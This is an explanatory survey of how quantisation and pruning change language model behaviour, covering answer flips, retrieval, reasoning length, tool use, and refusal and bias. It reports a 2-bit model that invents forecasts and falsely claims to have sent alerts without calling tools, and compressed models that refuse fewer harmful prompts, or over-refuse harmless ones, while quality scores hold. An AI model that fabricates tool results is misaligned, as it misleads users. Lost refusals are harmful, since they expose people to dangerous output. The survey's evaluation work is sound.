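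Suppose a model with these rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them and changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If it picked the new answers at random from the other options, a third of the 53 would be right. The actual share is usually higher, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If it were half, the model would gain about 26 right answers, and its accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point.

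### From divergence to flips

Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and flip rates rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. Felicio examined how to convert one into the other, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted how often their most probable next tokens differed. This definition of a flip is broader than a change between right and wrong answers, and it requires no answer key.

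The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of token choices have changed.

KL divergence is harder to interpret than flips because it can make improvements look larger than they are. When probabilities shift slightly, flips grow in proportion to the shift but KL divergence grows with its square, so halving the flips means cutting KL divergence to about a quarter. Quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding while the model is still learning, lowered KL divergence to 29–57% of its level under ordinary quantisation, but lowered flips only to 55–77% of theirs.

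The share of tokens that change at a given KL divergence also varied fourfold between models and texts. At 0.04 nats, it would range from about 3% to 11%. This is mainly because a few tokens can dominate the average divergence. In worked maths solutions, for example, most tokens are nearly certain and a handful account for most of the divergence.

KL divergence is still a good way to compare compressed versions of one model on one text. Among pairs of versions with clearly different flip rates, it misordered only 0.2%. When the two versions came from different models and texts, it misordered 10.8% of pairs, while total variation misordered 1.3%. Total variation is therefore better for comparisons across published reports, though its near-equality with flips has been observed but may not always hold. On code, the median ratio between the two was 0.91 for one newly tested model.

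Neither measure shows how much harm the changes do. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. So these measures can supplement accuracy but cannot replace it.

### Search results with no clear winner

If flips depend on the gap between first and second place, tasks with small gaps should have the most flips. One such task is retrieval, in which a model turns a query and documents into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantised models which kept their accuracy as classifiers changed 14 to 46% of their top search results. In the most direct comparison, which used one text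 model for both tasks, 4-bit quantisation changed 8.6% of the model's classifications and 41.2% of its top results.

They also state that a top result is safe when its lead over the runner-up is at least twice the largest change in any score. Suppose the top two documents score 0.80 and 0.75. If no score moves by more than 0.02, the worst case is 0.78 against 0.77, and the order holds. If scores can move by 0.03, the worst case is 0.77 against 0.78, and the documents swap places.

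About 86% of the classification inputs met this condition, but only 3.5% of the retrieval queries did. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to training. A classifier learns to score the correct class above every other class, while a retrieval model learns to score a relevant document above a sample of irrelevant ones. The retrieval model is therefore never trained to separate the best document from the second best.

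Failing the condition makes a change possible but not certain, and a new top result may be as good as the old one. Zhou and colleagues used human relevance labels to check how often it was. When a relevant document lost first place, an irrelevant one replaced it in 66% of cases. Much of this did not show in average scores. Compressing CLIP, a model that matches captions with images, to 4 bits changed 24.6% of its top results and lost about one in nine of the correct ones. It also produced new correct results, so the usual score fell by only 1.3%.

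Changes in retrieval can also affect a chatbot that looks up documents before answering. In a test with 2,255 questions, Zhou and colleagues compressed the model that encoded the queries but not the model that wrote the answers. Between 24 and 32% of the answers changed, while the share that exactly matched the answer key moved by at most 1.6 points. Some of the changed answers may have differed only in wording, but more turned from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

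A small gap can also serve as a warning, since measuring it requires no answer key. Zhou and colleagues recovered 85 to 93% of the lost accuracy by sending the quarter of classification inputs with the smallest gaps to the uncompressed model. This would not work for retrieval, where nearly every query has a small gap. Most of their models process images or encode text, so the percentages may not carry over to chat models, but the condition applies to any system that picks the highest-scoring option.

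### Whether uncertainty survives compression

A flip does less harm if the compressed model's probabilities still show that the decision was close. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) tests this on 12 models with conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers. The method uses questions with known answers to find a cut-off at which the list contains the right option 90% of the time, then applies that cut-off to new questions. A less certain model needs longer lists to reach 90%, so the average list length measures uncertainty.

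Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". On HellaSwag, 4-bit AWQ raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 59.6% to 61.2%, but the average length of its lists also grew, from 2.83 to 3.13 options. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the model had improved. The effect was modest, and rounding only the weights to 4 bits usually left accuracy and list length close to the baseline.

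The larger effects came with obvious losses of accuracy. When one method rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama-2-7B to 4 bits, the average list grew from 3.09 to 5.65 of the six options, and accuracy fell from 47% to 22%. Pruning had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B in a reading comprehension test. Its average list grew only from 1.89 to 2.06 options as Wanda removed up to 40% of the weights. Between 40% and 50%, the list grew to 2.53 options and accuracy dropped from 81% to 59%. An accuracy test would have revealed both failures, so the reason to test uncertainty separately is smaller effects like the one in Llama-2-13B.

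The 90% guarantee holds only if someone recalculates the cut-off for the compressed model, and only on average. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) warns that a system may reach 90% overall but fall short for a rare or high-stakes subgroup.

### Are flips only guesses?

If flips happen mainly on close decisions, the baseline's answers to those questions may have been only guesses. In that case, replacing one guess with another would do no harm.

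For some tests this is largely right. WinoGrande has two options per question, so guessing gives 50%. In the study by Rababah and colleagues, Vicuna-7B scored 52% on it both before compression and at 6 bits, and the formula above gives a flip rate of about 45%. Two sets of random guesses would disagree 50% of the time. The uncompressed model was barely better than guessing, so we can learn very little about compression from the flips.

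But a narrow lead can still reflect more than a guess. A model that always picks its most probable option will answer a question correctly every time, even if the right option leads by only 0.50 to 0.40, and users lose that correct answer if it flips. Confidence is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) notes that models can be overconfident in wrong answers as well as right ones. In the closed-book tests by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, the baseline's confidence did not fully explain which facts the compressed models lost.

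One could test the objection for a particular model by sorting the flips by the baseline's lead. The objection would be strong if, in nearly all of the 115 flips in the invented example, the baseline led by less than 0.05. A flip on a question where the baseline led by 0.50 requires a total variation of at least 0.25, which is hard to dismiss as noise.

Running the unchanged baseline twice also helps. Rababah and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs with probability scoring, so any flip under that method must come from the compression or from a difference in set-up. But if the model samples its answers at random, some answers may differ between runs even without compression. A flip rate of 11.5% after compression would be much less alarming if two baseline runs already differed on 9% of the items.

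Answers can vary slightly even without sampling. Felicio found that in 16-bit arithmetic the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of 1.2% of steps, so a tiny numerical difference could change which one the model picks. Two identical runs do not show that the baseline's answers are stable, because nothing disturbed the model between them. Rewording the prompts or reordering the options would be a stricter test. If that flips as many of the baseline's answers as compression does, then compression has no more effect on them than a trivial change to the input.

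### When cancelling flips still matter

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the test closely resembles the intended task. Someone who needs only the same number of right answers, on questions of equal importance, can ignore changes from right to wrong that are offset by as many changes from wrong to right.

Flips matter more when people rely on particular answers. If a company checks its model's replies to 500 common customer questions and then compresses the model, it can no longer rely on that check, even if the number of correct replies stays the same. Exact agreement also matters for stored answers and for automated tests that compare a new version's output with the old one's. If a service runs the same model at different precisions on different servers, two users may get different answers to the same question.

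Speculative decoding, a common use of compressed models, speeds up a large model by having a smaller or compressed one draft the next few tokens. In its simplest form, the large model keeps only the tokens it would have chosen itself. Every disagreement therefore wastes part of the draft and reduces the speedup, even if the rejected token was just as good.

Gains and losses may also differ in importance. If the 60 lost answers in the invented example were about drug doses and the 55 new ones about film history, a hospital would be much worse off than a half-point drop in accuracy suggests. Gains for one group of users can also offset losses for another, and in bias tests, answers that flip in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged. Anyone who has run both models on the same questions can check for this by reading the answers that were right before and are wrong now.

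## Writing answers, long reasoning and tool use after compression

Researchers mostly count flips on multiple-choice tests, but in ordinary use a model usually has to write its own answer, sometimes after thousands of tokens of reasoning or a series of calls to other software. Compression can damage these abilities even when multiple-choice scores hardly change.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

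A model passes a multiple-choice item as long as it gives the correct option a higher probability than the other options. To write the same answer, it has to rank the first token above every other token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 in the Qwen3 models), do the same for each later token, and then stop.

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane. Before compression, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.50 and Sydney 0.25. After compression, it gives Canberra 0.30, Sydney 0.35 and Melbourne 0.10. It still picks Canberra from the list, because Sydney isn't on it, but without the list it now writes "Sydney". A better test would have included Sydney, but no list can include every wrong answer a model might write.

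Written answers are also harder to grade. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, compared several ways of scoring Llama-3.1-8B on 100 GSM8K problems. Human graders and GPT-4 Turbo both gave it 81%, but the standard evaluation harness gave it 22%. On easy ARC questions, human graders accepted 93% of its answers, while a script that searched for answers in a fixed format accepted 3%. If compression changes how a model phrases its answers, a crude grader can report a loss of ability that users would not notice.

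### Answers that a model recognises but no longer writes

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities by asking a model the same questions in both formats. They kept only the questions that the uncompressed model answered correctly both ways, removed half of its weights with Wanda, and asked those questions again.

The researchers' main model was Qwen3-8B. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a reading test whose prompts include a passage with the answer. They chose many languages because the same pruning harms some much more than others. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili, which gave them plenty of errors to study.

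Of the questions that the original model had answered correctly both in multiple-choice form and in writing, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 28%. The share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. The share hardly changed when Wen and colleagues used wrong options that closely resembled the right one, so easy options do not explain the result.

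On these questions, the correct answer's first token had dropped from first place to a median rank of 3.5. On questions that the uncompressed model had already got wrong, the median rank was 17. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers an answer's rank instead of erasing the answer.

Wider searches support this. When the model wrote the most probable token at each step, as is usual, pruning reduced its accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% on a subset of the questions. When the researchers instead drew ten random answers per question, the correct one appeared among them 57.0% of the time before pruning and 56.3% afterwards. Beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step, also reduced the loss to 2.9 points. Drawing ten answers is less useful in practice than these figures suggest, because a user who doesn't know the answer cannot tell which of the ten is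 right.

Adding a single worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. The worked example may have helped partly by showing what kind of answer the grading program accepted. Some of the pruned model's lost answers were probably less specific rather than wrong. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century", which the grading program marked wrong because it did not contain the expected text.

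The study also provides limited evidence about knowledge, since the prompt included the passage and the model did not have to recall the answer from its weights. The correct token may have stayed near the top because it appeared in the text. The closed-book trivia tests described earlier are better evidence on whether compression removes facts.

In some cases, pruning damaged recognition too. The smaller Qwen3 models, starting at 0.6 billion weights, lost at least as much on multiple choice as on written answers, and only the versions with 8 and 14 billion weights showed a clear gap. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than both yet had the largest share of answers that it recognised without writing them (50%). Results also varied by language. Ten samples recovered 59% of the pruned Qwen3-8B's wrong answers in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where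 the model may have actually lost more of the answers. Calibrating on text in all nine languages raised accuracy in both formats but did not narrow the gap between them.

### Removing layers and repairing the damage

Deleting whole layers can have much more severe effects. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, choosing the layers that changed their input the least. They then retrained the models on 1 million or 4.48 million tokens of mixed examples, with answers written by each model's unpruned version. The table shows scores as a percentage of the unpruned model's score after pruning, after the shorter retraining and after the longer retraining.

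| Model | Layers removed | Function calling | GSM8K maths | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0 → 88 → 90 | 7 → 38 → 58 | 76 → 115 → 115 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0 → 54 → 62 | 0 → 21 → 29 | 57 → 67 → 67 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5 → 93 → 77 | 6 → 15 → 34 | 87 → 96 → 94 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4 → 97 → 98 | 2 → 21 → 37 | 72 → 81 → 80 |

Function calling means writing a request to an outside program, with the right function name and arguments in a strict format. Performance on this and on maths collapsed in all four models. MMLU, which requires only a comparison of four letters, fell much less relative to the unpruned scores. Llama kept 76% of its MMLU score, but that score was only 32% before pruning, so it fell to about 24%, which is what guessing would achieve. Reporting scores as a share of the baseline can therefore make a complete loss look moderate.

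Much of the damage to function calling was to the format of the calls. After pruning, only 6% of Llama's attempts and none of Qwen's could be read as function calls. This may explain why a short retraining restored so much of the models' function-calling ability.

Maths recovered far less, even though the training problems came from GSM8K's own training set. Dhoka and colleagues warn that such similarity between training and test material probably makes all the recoveries look better than they would be on other tasks. Longer retraining improved maths scores in every model but lowered SmolLM2's function-calling score. In three of the four models, training small adapters in every layer worked better than fully training the last three layers. A more elaborate method, which used 21 trial runs to choose the mix of training data, did no better than training for longer once the researchers accounted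 for those runs.

Pruning also reduced the share of unsafe prompts that the models refused in a standard test, from 66–97% to 29–51%. The effect of retraining depended on whether the data included refusals. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. When the retraining data included refusals, the pruned model again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. When it didn't, the model refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones.

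The original Qwen model and the second retrained version behave very differently, but they score 73% and 72% on a combined measure that averages correct refusals and correct compliance. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful. A model that can barely write a valid function call may also be unable to write usable instructions for anything dangerous.

### How small errors add up

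In a long task, a small loss of reliability at each step can have a large effect on the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. Compare a baseline that succeeds at 99.5% of steps with a compressed version that succeeds at 99%:

| Steps | Baseline | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99% |
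| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 78% | 61% |
| 200 | 37% | 13% |

A drop of half a percentage point in single-step accuracy would be hard to detect in a test with a few hundred questions, but it cuts the success rate on a 200-step task by almost two thirds.

The example assumes that every error is fatal, but a model may notice a mistake and correct it. If the compressed version corrected half of its errors, it would be back at about 37%. The calculation shows how a short test could miss a serious problem, but not how serious the problem will be for a particular model.

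Srivastava and colleagues report results that fit this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.5% on GSM8K, while a version with two of every four weights removed scored 51.9%. On sorting lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, where a single misplaced number makes the whole answer wrong, the score fell from 60.1% to 15.9%. The tasks also differ in other ways, so accumulating errors may not be the only reason for the larger drop on sorting.

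More direct evidence comes from Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*. Some recent models, including Qwen3.8-27B, summarise the text so far in a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that they update after each token. Servers can save memory by storing this state with fewer bits, but then it is rounded again at every step of writing, and part of the old error remains. In simplified form:

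error now = a × previous error + new rounding error

Here a is the fraction of the old state that the model keeps. If every new rounding error had the same size and direction, the total would approach 10 times a single error when a is 0.9, and 100 times when a is 0.99. Real rounding errors partly cancel, but a state that lasts longer still has more time to accumulate them. In Qwen3.8-27B, the parts of the state that kept information longest tended to have the largest errors.

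Rounding the state to 8 bits lowered Qwen3.8-27B's average from 80.6% to 71.9% on seven tasks that require long answers, but only from 87.8% to 86.3% on six that require short ones. At 6 bits, the model lost 36 points on the long tasks and 5 on the short ones. The long tasks were also harder, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Yao and colleagues avoided almost all of the loss by giving more bits to the longest-lasting parts of the state and scaling its rows and columns separately. With an average of 6.4 bits, the model again scored 80.6% on the long tasks.

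### Longer reasoning without better answers

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before answering. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five such models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Coarse quantisation often made their reasoning longer and less accurate. Before quantisation, the smallest model solved 85.6% of the competition-style maths problems in MATH-500 and used an average of 5,200 tokens. With 3-bit GPTQ it solved 71.6% and used 6,800 tokens, and with 3-bit AWQ it solved 47.0% and used 23,400.

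Across 28 combinations of model and quantisation setting, changes in accuracy and changes in reasoning length had a rank correlation of −0.73, so the models that lost the most accuracy generally grew the most verbose. Among the exceptions was the 8-billion-weight Llama model with 3-bit AWQ, which lost 14.5 points of average accuracy while its reasoning grew by only about 5%. Normal reasoning length therefore does not show that a quantised model still reasons well.

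To test whether the extra reasoning itself causes errors, Lotfi and colleagues sorted the smallest model's wrong answers on MATH-500, using GPT-5 for most of the sorting. The original model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it in 19 of its 72 errors. With 3-bit AWQ, this happened in 139 of 265 errors.

The probabilities changed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. Such words tend to appear where several next tokens have similar probabilities, so a small shift can easily change which one is chosen, as it can change the answer to a close multiple-choice question. But here one changed token can start a new line of reasoning.

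Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the scores of 50 such words during generation. The accuracy of the 3-bit AWQ model rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, and its reasoning shrank from 23,400 to 12,900 tokens. Lowering the scores of random tokens had no comparable effect. This is fairly good evidence that excessive hesitation causes some of the errors, though the model remained 24 points below its baseline. The gain is probably overstated, because they report results for the penalty strength that worked best in each case. The penalty also shortened the reasoning of unquantised models, so quantisation seems to worsen an existing weakness.

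Sometimes reasoning gets longer while accuracy stays the same. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compared six reasoning tests with three general ones (HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU-Pro). These were the results for two Qwen3 models, with average accuracy in per cent:

| Version | General tests | Reasoning tests | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, baseline | 63.7 | 72.5 | |
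| 4-bit AWQ | 63.3 | 73.2 | +8% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 60.7 | 71.6 | +12% |
| 4-bit plain rounding | 65.3 | 61.2 | +42.5% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 61.0 | 67.1 | +49% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 60.3 | 45.7 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, baseline | 73.0 | 74.8 | |
| 4-bit AWQ | 71.7 | 74.1 | +14% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 73.0 | 74.6 | +4% |
| 4-bit plain rounding | 72.3 | 75.6 | +43% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 71.3 | 74.7 | +19% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 68.7 | 68.4 | +33% |

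Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. But plain rounding to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the reasoning tests by 11 points, while its score on the general tests rose slightly. Someone who ran only the general tests would have missed the drop. In Qwen3-30B, plain rounding left accuracy intact on both groups of tests but made the reasoning 43% longer.

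Extra tokens can cancel the time that quantisation saves. If a quantised model writes 1.3 times as many tokens per second, it loses its speed advantage once its answers are 30% longer. In one test by Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits, although the 4-bit calculations were 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast per token. The 4-bit version still needed less memory, which may be the main reason for compressing the model.

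The choice of calibration text made a surprisingly large difference. When Lian and colleagues calibrated a 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-4B on Wikipedia text, it averaged 28% and used about 30,000 tokens per answer. When they calibrated it on maths reasoning written by the original model, it averaged 65% and used about 12,000. Calibration sources are usually tested on short multiple-choice questions, which could easily miss an effect like this.

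### Tool use

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Lian and colleagues tested the two Qwen3 models on function calling over several turns, with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens per step. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the tokens per task by the success rate.

| Version | Tasks completed | Reasoning tokens per task | Tool calls per task | Tokens per completed task |
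|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, baseline | 52.1% | 6,556 | 7.6 | 12,600 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 50.9% | 7,425 | 7.9 | 14,600 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 31.4% | 7,455 | 7.4 | 23,800 |
| Qwen3-30B, baseline | 55.9% | 5,351 | 7.4 | 9,600 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 54.1% | 5,488 | 7.6 | 10,100 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 47.3% | 6,611 | 7.5 | 14,000 |

The number of tool calls barely changed, but at 3 bits, Qwen3-4B used nearly twice as many tokens per completed task. An operator who monitored only the number of tool calls would miss this increase.

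To find out where tool use breaks down, Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three Polish-focused models in six GGUF formats. The 67 tasks took place in a simulated weather service with five tools, and the harder ones required up to six calls in sequence. Most requests were in Polish, while the tool definitions were in English. Two of the models are related, since Bielik-Minitron-7B is the pruned and distilled version of Bielik-11B. The third, PLLuM-8B, is a Polish adaptation of Llama 3.1. These are the percentages of tasks that they passed:

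| Precision | Bielik-11B | Bielik-Minitron-7B | PLLuM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 80.6 | 44.8 | 19.4 |
| 6-bit | 83.6 | 46.3 | 17.9 |
| 5-bit | 74.6 | 52.2 | 10.4 |
| 4-bit | 53.7 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| 3-bit | 71.6 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| 2-bit | 4.5 | 14.9 | 1.5 |

All three models collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. Bielik-11B's dip at 4 bits is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Prejzner removed tasks that shared the same prompt and corrected for the number of comparisons. PLLuM did so badly on the easy tasks at 8 bits that it failed the study's entry requirement, so its results provide less evidence than those of the other two models.

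The models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, Bielik-11B answered immediately without calling any tools in 37 of its 64 failures, and in all but one of these it invented a temperature or forecast or falsely claimed to have sent an alert. In 18 cases it reused the pattern of an example sentence from its instructions. Bielik-Minitron-7B typically took four steps before failing and used about six times as many tokens. PLLuM made the same kinds of mistake at every precision, mostly wrong values and calls in the wrong order.

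Some failures were simple formatting errors unrelated to low precision. Even at 8 bits, Bielik-Minitron-7B often wrote the third tool's name in the wrong field, so the call never ran. On one group of six such tasks, an automatic repair turned five failures into passes. Such a repair would not help with a model that invents results without calling any tool, so developers need to read the failures of the particular model they are compressing.

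A grading flaw initially made the collapse appear at the wrong bit width. In an earlier version of the test, some expected answers had awkward decimals such as 7.76, and models that correctly rounded an intermediate result failed the task. In that version, scores appeared to drop sharply between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner changed the tasks so that rounding made no difference, that drop was no longer significant, and the clear collapse was one step lower.

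### When compression does little harm

The worst results above come from 2-bit or 3-bit rounding, heavy pruning or very small models. Milder compression often has little effect, even on hard tasks. Lotfi and colleagues found that rounding the smallest model's weights, activations and stored attention data to 8 bits largely preserved its accuracy and kept its reasoning close to the original length. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ did the same. In tests by Lian and colleagues, both methods at 4 bits kept the two Qwen3 models within about a point of their baselines on reasoning, and GPTQ lowered their tool-use scores by less than two points.

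Yao and colleagues tested larger and more recent models on seven demanding benchmarks. These are the scores before and after 4-bit AWQ, with the recurrent state left at full precision:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi-Linear-48B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85.3 → 85.2 | 54.5 → 52.8 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 84.9 → 85.1 | 76.8 → 74.7 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 87.7 → 82.9 | 68.3 → 59.8 |
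| HMMT 2026 (competition maths) | 74.2 → 71.8 | 45.1 → 41.9 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 97.6 → 97.2 | 93.3 → 93.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 80.8 → 81.1 | 69.7 → 66.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.7 → 52.0 | 23.0 → 22.8 |
| Average | 80.6 → 79.3 | 61.5 → 59.0 |

For most purposes, a loss of 1.3 points is acceptable for weights that take up about a quarter of the space. Qwen3.8-27B's programming and science scores barely changed. Both models lost the most on AIME, at 4.8 and 8.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems, but the models attempted each one many times, so random variation in the sampled answers is unlikely to explain all of the loss. The hardest tasks seem worth checking separately, even when 4-bit rounding does almost no harm on average.

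Rounding to 8 bits can also hurt performance. The same Qwen model that tolerated 4-bit weights lost nearly nine points on long tasks when its recurrent state was rounded to 8 bits. The effect depends on which numbers a method rounds and how often it rounds them, so a label such as "8-bit" or "4-bit" is not very informative unless it also specifies what was compressed.

Long inputs and long answers need separate tests. Yao and colleagues tested their method for compressing the recurrent state by having models find a piece of information planted in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B scored 100% both before and after compression to an average of 4.6 bits. On 13 tasks from LongBench, a collection of tests with longer documents, its average score fell only from 57.2% to 57.0%.

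These results are encouraging, but a test on which the original model scores 100% may be too easy to reveal a small loss. They also come from a method designed to protect long-lasting information, so they don't show that plain rounding would do as well. The method rounds the state as the model writes, so a short answer to a long document probably gives errors little time to build up. A harder test would require the model to connect facts from several parts of a long document and then write a long answer about them.

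## Refusal and bias after compression and fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and avoid stereotypes. Perplexity and the usual accuracy tests don't measure these behaviours, so a model might lose them after compression or fine-tuning without its scores dropping.

BBQ is a common test of stereotyping, made up of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer. For example, if an old man and a young man visit a phone shop, and the question is which of them struggles with technology, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

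Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Perplexity*, an early study of compressed models, that heavy pruning seemed to make Llama-2 models less toxic. With magnitude pruning, toxicity fell almost to zero because the models wrote gibberish, which the grading program classed as harmless. When the models only had to choose between given answers, stereotyping mostly stayed the same or grew. Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits changed little in either kind of test, but later results are less reassuring.

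### Refusal in models that keep their quality

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quality and safety in 51 versions of six models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. Eleven versions used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ, and most of the others used GGUF at up to seven levels of precision. The study measured quality with a coherence score and with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a model's text with a reference answer. Its safety tests measured refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), truthfulness, and stereotyping on BBQ.

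Kadadekar looked for versions that a quality test would approve although their safety had deteriorated. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points and refusal fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this rule:

| Model | Version | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
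| Phi-2 | 4-bit GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds. Both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B also became less safe, but their quality collapsed too, so a quality test would have identified them as degraded.

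The number of bits cannot explain these losses, because refusal changed by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models in the 4-bit GGUF format Q4_K_M, according to an AI judge. Part of the difference may come from the test set-up. Kadadekar added the AWQ and GPTQ results to an earlier GGUF evaluation and ran each format in different software. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) points out that departing from the request template a chat model expects can itself make the model produce unsafe text. An 8-point rise in BERTScore after compression also suggests that something besides the rounding had changed. Running the 16-bit models in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would help to show whether the set-up contributed.

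The size of the losses also depends on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar used both a script that matches text patterns and an AI judge, and the two differed by 65 points on one version of Mistral-7B. Models that refused less also began their refusals in more varied ways, which the script could easily miss. The changes in the table probably come from the script, because the judge's largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. At the 3-bit level, the judge's largest change was 8.2 points, so the 3-bit Llama-3.2-1B would not qualify as a hidden danger by its count. Kadadekar reports that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 answers and changed none of the classifications. The largest losses are convincing by either count, but those just above 10 points are less certain.

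Kadadekar also calculated how each quality measure correlated with each safety measure across the versions of each model. All 36 pairings correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Unrelated measures would usually give the same result, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the sign of each correlation were a coin toss, all six models would agree on a given pairing only once in 32 times. The finding is evidence against a strong relationship that holds for every model, but it does not show that quality and safety move in opposite directions.

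Kadadekar tested whether four measurements of activations could identify unsafe versions among 17 of the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ models, and none did so reliably. The "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that earlier research had linked to refusing, stayed almost the same in every quantised model (cosine similarity above 0.97), even where refusal rates had fallen sharply. Rounding errors were 1.39 times as large in neurons that respond strongly to harmful prompts as in other neurons, but this was equally true of safe and unsafe versions. With only 17 models, the study could have missed weaker relationships.

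An index based on how refusals were worded worked better. It flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed versions as low-risk. But Kadadekar developed it on those same 45 versions, so it may do worse on new ones. It also requires the model's answers to harmful prompts, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly.

One researcher ran the audit, using only English prompts without follow-up questions and AI judges instead of human graders. It still gives good reason to test refusal directly in small quantised models. It provides little evidence about larger ones, and Ferrara's results below show that refusal can persist under much coarser rounding in a model with 27 billion weights.

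### Biased answers that cancel out

Individual answers can flip without changing the overall bias score, just as they can without changing overall accuracy. Hua and colleagues compared ten models with 50 quantised versions on 13 sets of bias questions. On BBQ and a word-association test, the quantised model gave a different answer in 13 to 14% of cases, although the overall bias score had not changed significantly. The figure was 21% on a multi-turn conversation test.

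The multiple-choice figures are more reliable than the conversation figures because they come directly from the model's probabilities. For the conversations, another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each answer as harmful or not. In a validation check, only 40 to 55% of the changes it flagged on some of the open-ended tests were real, so the 21% may be too high.

As with other flips, most of the changes were in answers the original model was unsure about. Its very uncertain answers changed 10 to 20% of the time, compared with less than 2% for confident answers on most of the tests. Rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9 to 13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

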